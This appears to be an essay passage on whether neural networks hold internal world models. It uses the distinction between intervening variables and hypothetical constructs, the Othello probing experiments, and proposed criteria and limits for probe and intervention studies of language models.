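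In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale, who later defended Skinner against Chomsky, and Paul Meehl distinguished two kinds of theoretical term. An intervening variable summarizes observations, while a hypothetical construct is an entity or process that theorists propose but nobody has yet observed. Roitblat explains the distinction with their example from electricity. Resistance is an intervening variable, calculated by dividing the voltage across a wire by the current through it. A wire that carries 2 amps at 10 volts has a resistance of 5 ohms, and saying that the current is low *because* the resistance is high only restates those measurements. Electrons are hypothetical constructs. They have properties of their own, and their collisions with atoms explain why the wire has that resistance.

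Roitblat complains that AI researchers switch between the two when they write about reasoning. A summary can still be useful for prediction. If the wire's resistance stays the same, the current at 20 volts will be 4 amps. Similarly, a model's score on one reasoning test may predict its score on another. But we can't use the score to predict what will happen if we change something inside the model.

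The Othello board began as a hypothetical construct in this sense. Researchers then found it in the network's activations and altered it, with the effects they had predicted. The claim is that certain activations record what is on each square and affect the next move, and the experiments could have shown that this was false. Nobody believes there is a real board inside the network. Roitblat similarly remarks that nobody believes there is a real hill inside a program that uses gradient descent, a training method that people often compare to walking downhill.

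Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for such claims. Based on these, someone who says that a model has a world model should specify four things before testing it:

1. What the internal state tracks, and for which inputs. In Othello, it is the owner of each square after any legal series of moves.
2. How to read the state. The method has to be simple, because a complicated probe could work out the answer itself.
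3. How well the same kind of method does on the input or the output alone. If it does just as well there, finding the state inside the network shows little.
4. Which outputs should change, and how, when someone alters the state.

The fourth requirement connects the internal state to behavior, so it also deals with Guthrie's objection that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought". A tic-tac-toe program that looked up every position from the list of moves would make no mistakes, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say it had a model of the game.

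A claim can meet these requirements and still cover only a small part of what a model does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote positive text when researchers held the neuron at one value and negative text when they held it at another. The neuron's value is enough to predict the tone of a review but not its words.

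### What these methods miss

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on the output. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could tell from the Othello network's activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which kind of rule it broke. They have not yet tested whether the network uses this information. Even when a network does use an internal state, its results may still be poor, as when the taxi network lost track of its position on an accurate map.

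A strong effect from an intervention does not prove that the network normally works that way, because a large enough change can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. In the first Othello experiment, changing a single layer was unlikely to work because later layers still had information about the original board, so the researchers changed several layers in turn. Chawla and colleagues changed all eight layers and acknowledge that this may be more than necessary.

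Explanations of large language models remain very incomplete. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it traced only part of the computation. For grammar, Futrell and Mahowald cite probes and interventions that reveal hierarchical sentence structure inside language models, some of it shared between languages. They add that the structure a model assigns to a sentence can be wrong. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most a collection of local world models in a general-purpose system, each useful for only some inputs. If so, finding one for board games or short sums gives little reason to expect one for medicine or law.
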